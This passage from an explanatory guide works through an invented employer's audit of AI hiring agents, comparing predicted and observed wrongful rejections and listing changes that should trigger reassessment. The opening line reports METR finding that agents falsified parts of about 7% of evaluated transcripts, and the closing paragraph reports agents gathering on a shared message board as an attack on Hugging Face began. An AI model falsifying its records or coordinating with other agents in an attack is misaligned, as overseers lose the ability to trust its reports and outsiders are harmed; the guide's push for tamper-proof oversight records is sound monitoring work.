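The agents shouldn't be able to edit this record. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The hiring panel has much less opportunity to do this, but storing the recruiter's corrections in a separate system would cost the employer little.

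### Comparing predictions with results

Near misses can be misleading on their own. Suppose the invented employer's panel screens 5,000 applications in three months. The register predicts 300 wrong verdicts, of which the recruiter should catch 75, leaving 225 wrongful rejections, but the recruiter catches only 40. The panel may be making fewer mistakes than expected, or the recruiter may be missing more of them.

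The employer can estimate how many of its rejections were wrong by having experienced staff carefully reread a random sample of them. Suppose it sent about 4,000 rejections, and the staff find that 30 out of a sample of 500 were wrong. That is 6%, which suggests about 240 wrong rejections in total.

| First three months (invented) | Predicted | Estimated from results |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts by the panel | 300 | 280 |
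| Caught by the recruiter | 75 | 40 |
| Wrongful rejections sent | 225 | 240 |
| Share the recruiter catches | 25% | 14% |

The total harm is close to the prediction, but only because two errors in the prediction partly cancel out. The panel makes slightly fewer mistakes than predicted, while the recruiter catches far fewer of them than predicted. Even allowing for chance in the sample of 500, the recruiter's catch rate is probably between 11% and 19%. The employer should therefore investigate the recruiter's workload before spending money on the agents. The results also support the safety factor, since 280 wrong verdicts in 5,000 applications is 5.6%, or 1.9 times the 3% from the original test.

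The comparison should cover consequences as well as counts. The employer could offer interviews to the 30 people it found and record how many could still benefit. If someone else already had the job in 18 cases, the register's description of a rejection as "reversible until someone else has the job" would be technically correct but too optimistic. Three months without a legal claim would be only weak evidence.

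### When to repeat the assessment

A yearly review isn't enough if the system changes in between. Besides retesting after updates, Reid and colleagues suggest comparing later performance with measurements from the launch, so that a gradual decline doesn't go unnoticed. Different changes affect different parts of the assessment:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new base model or prompt | The failure rate overall and for each group, and any overlap with the mistakes of a checking agent |
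| A new permission | The tracing of failures to harms, starting with what the agents could now do to outsiders |
| More applications, or a second department | The number of people at risk, and the recruiter's catch rate with the extra work |
| A new shared tool or folder | The list of agents that can affect each other |
| An incident involving similar agents elsewhere | The register, to see whether it includes that failure and everyone it harmed |

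If agents share infrastructure, the number running at once should also trigger a review. METR found that many more agents joined the message board after OpenAI launched additional batches on 10 and 11 July, and that messages peaked on 11 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face began.
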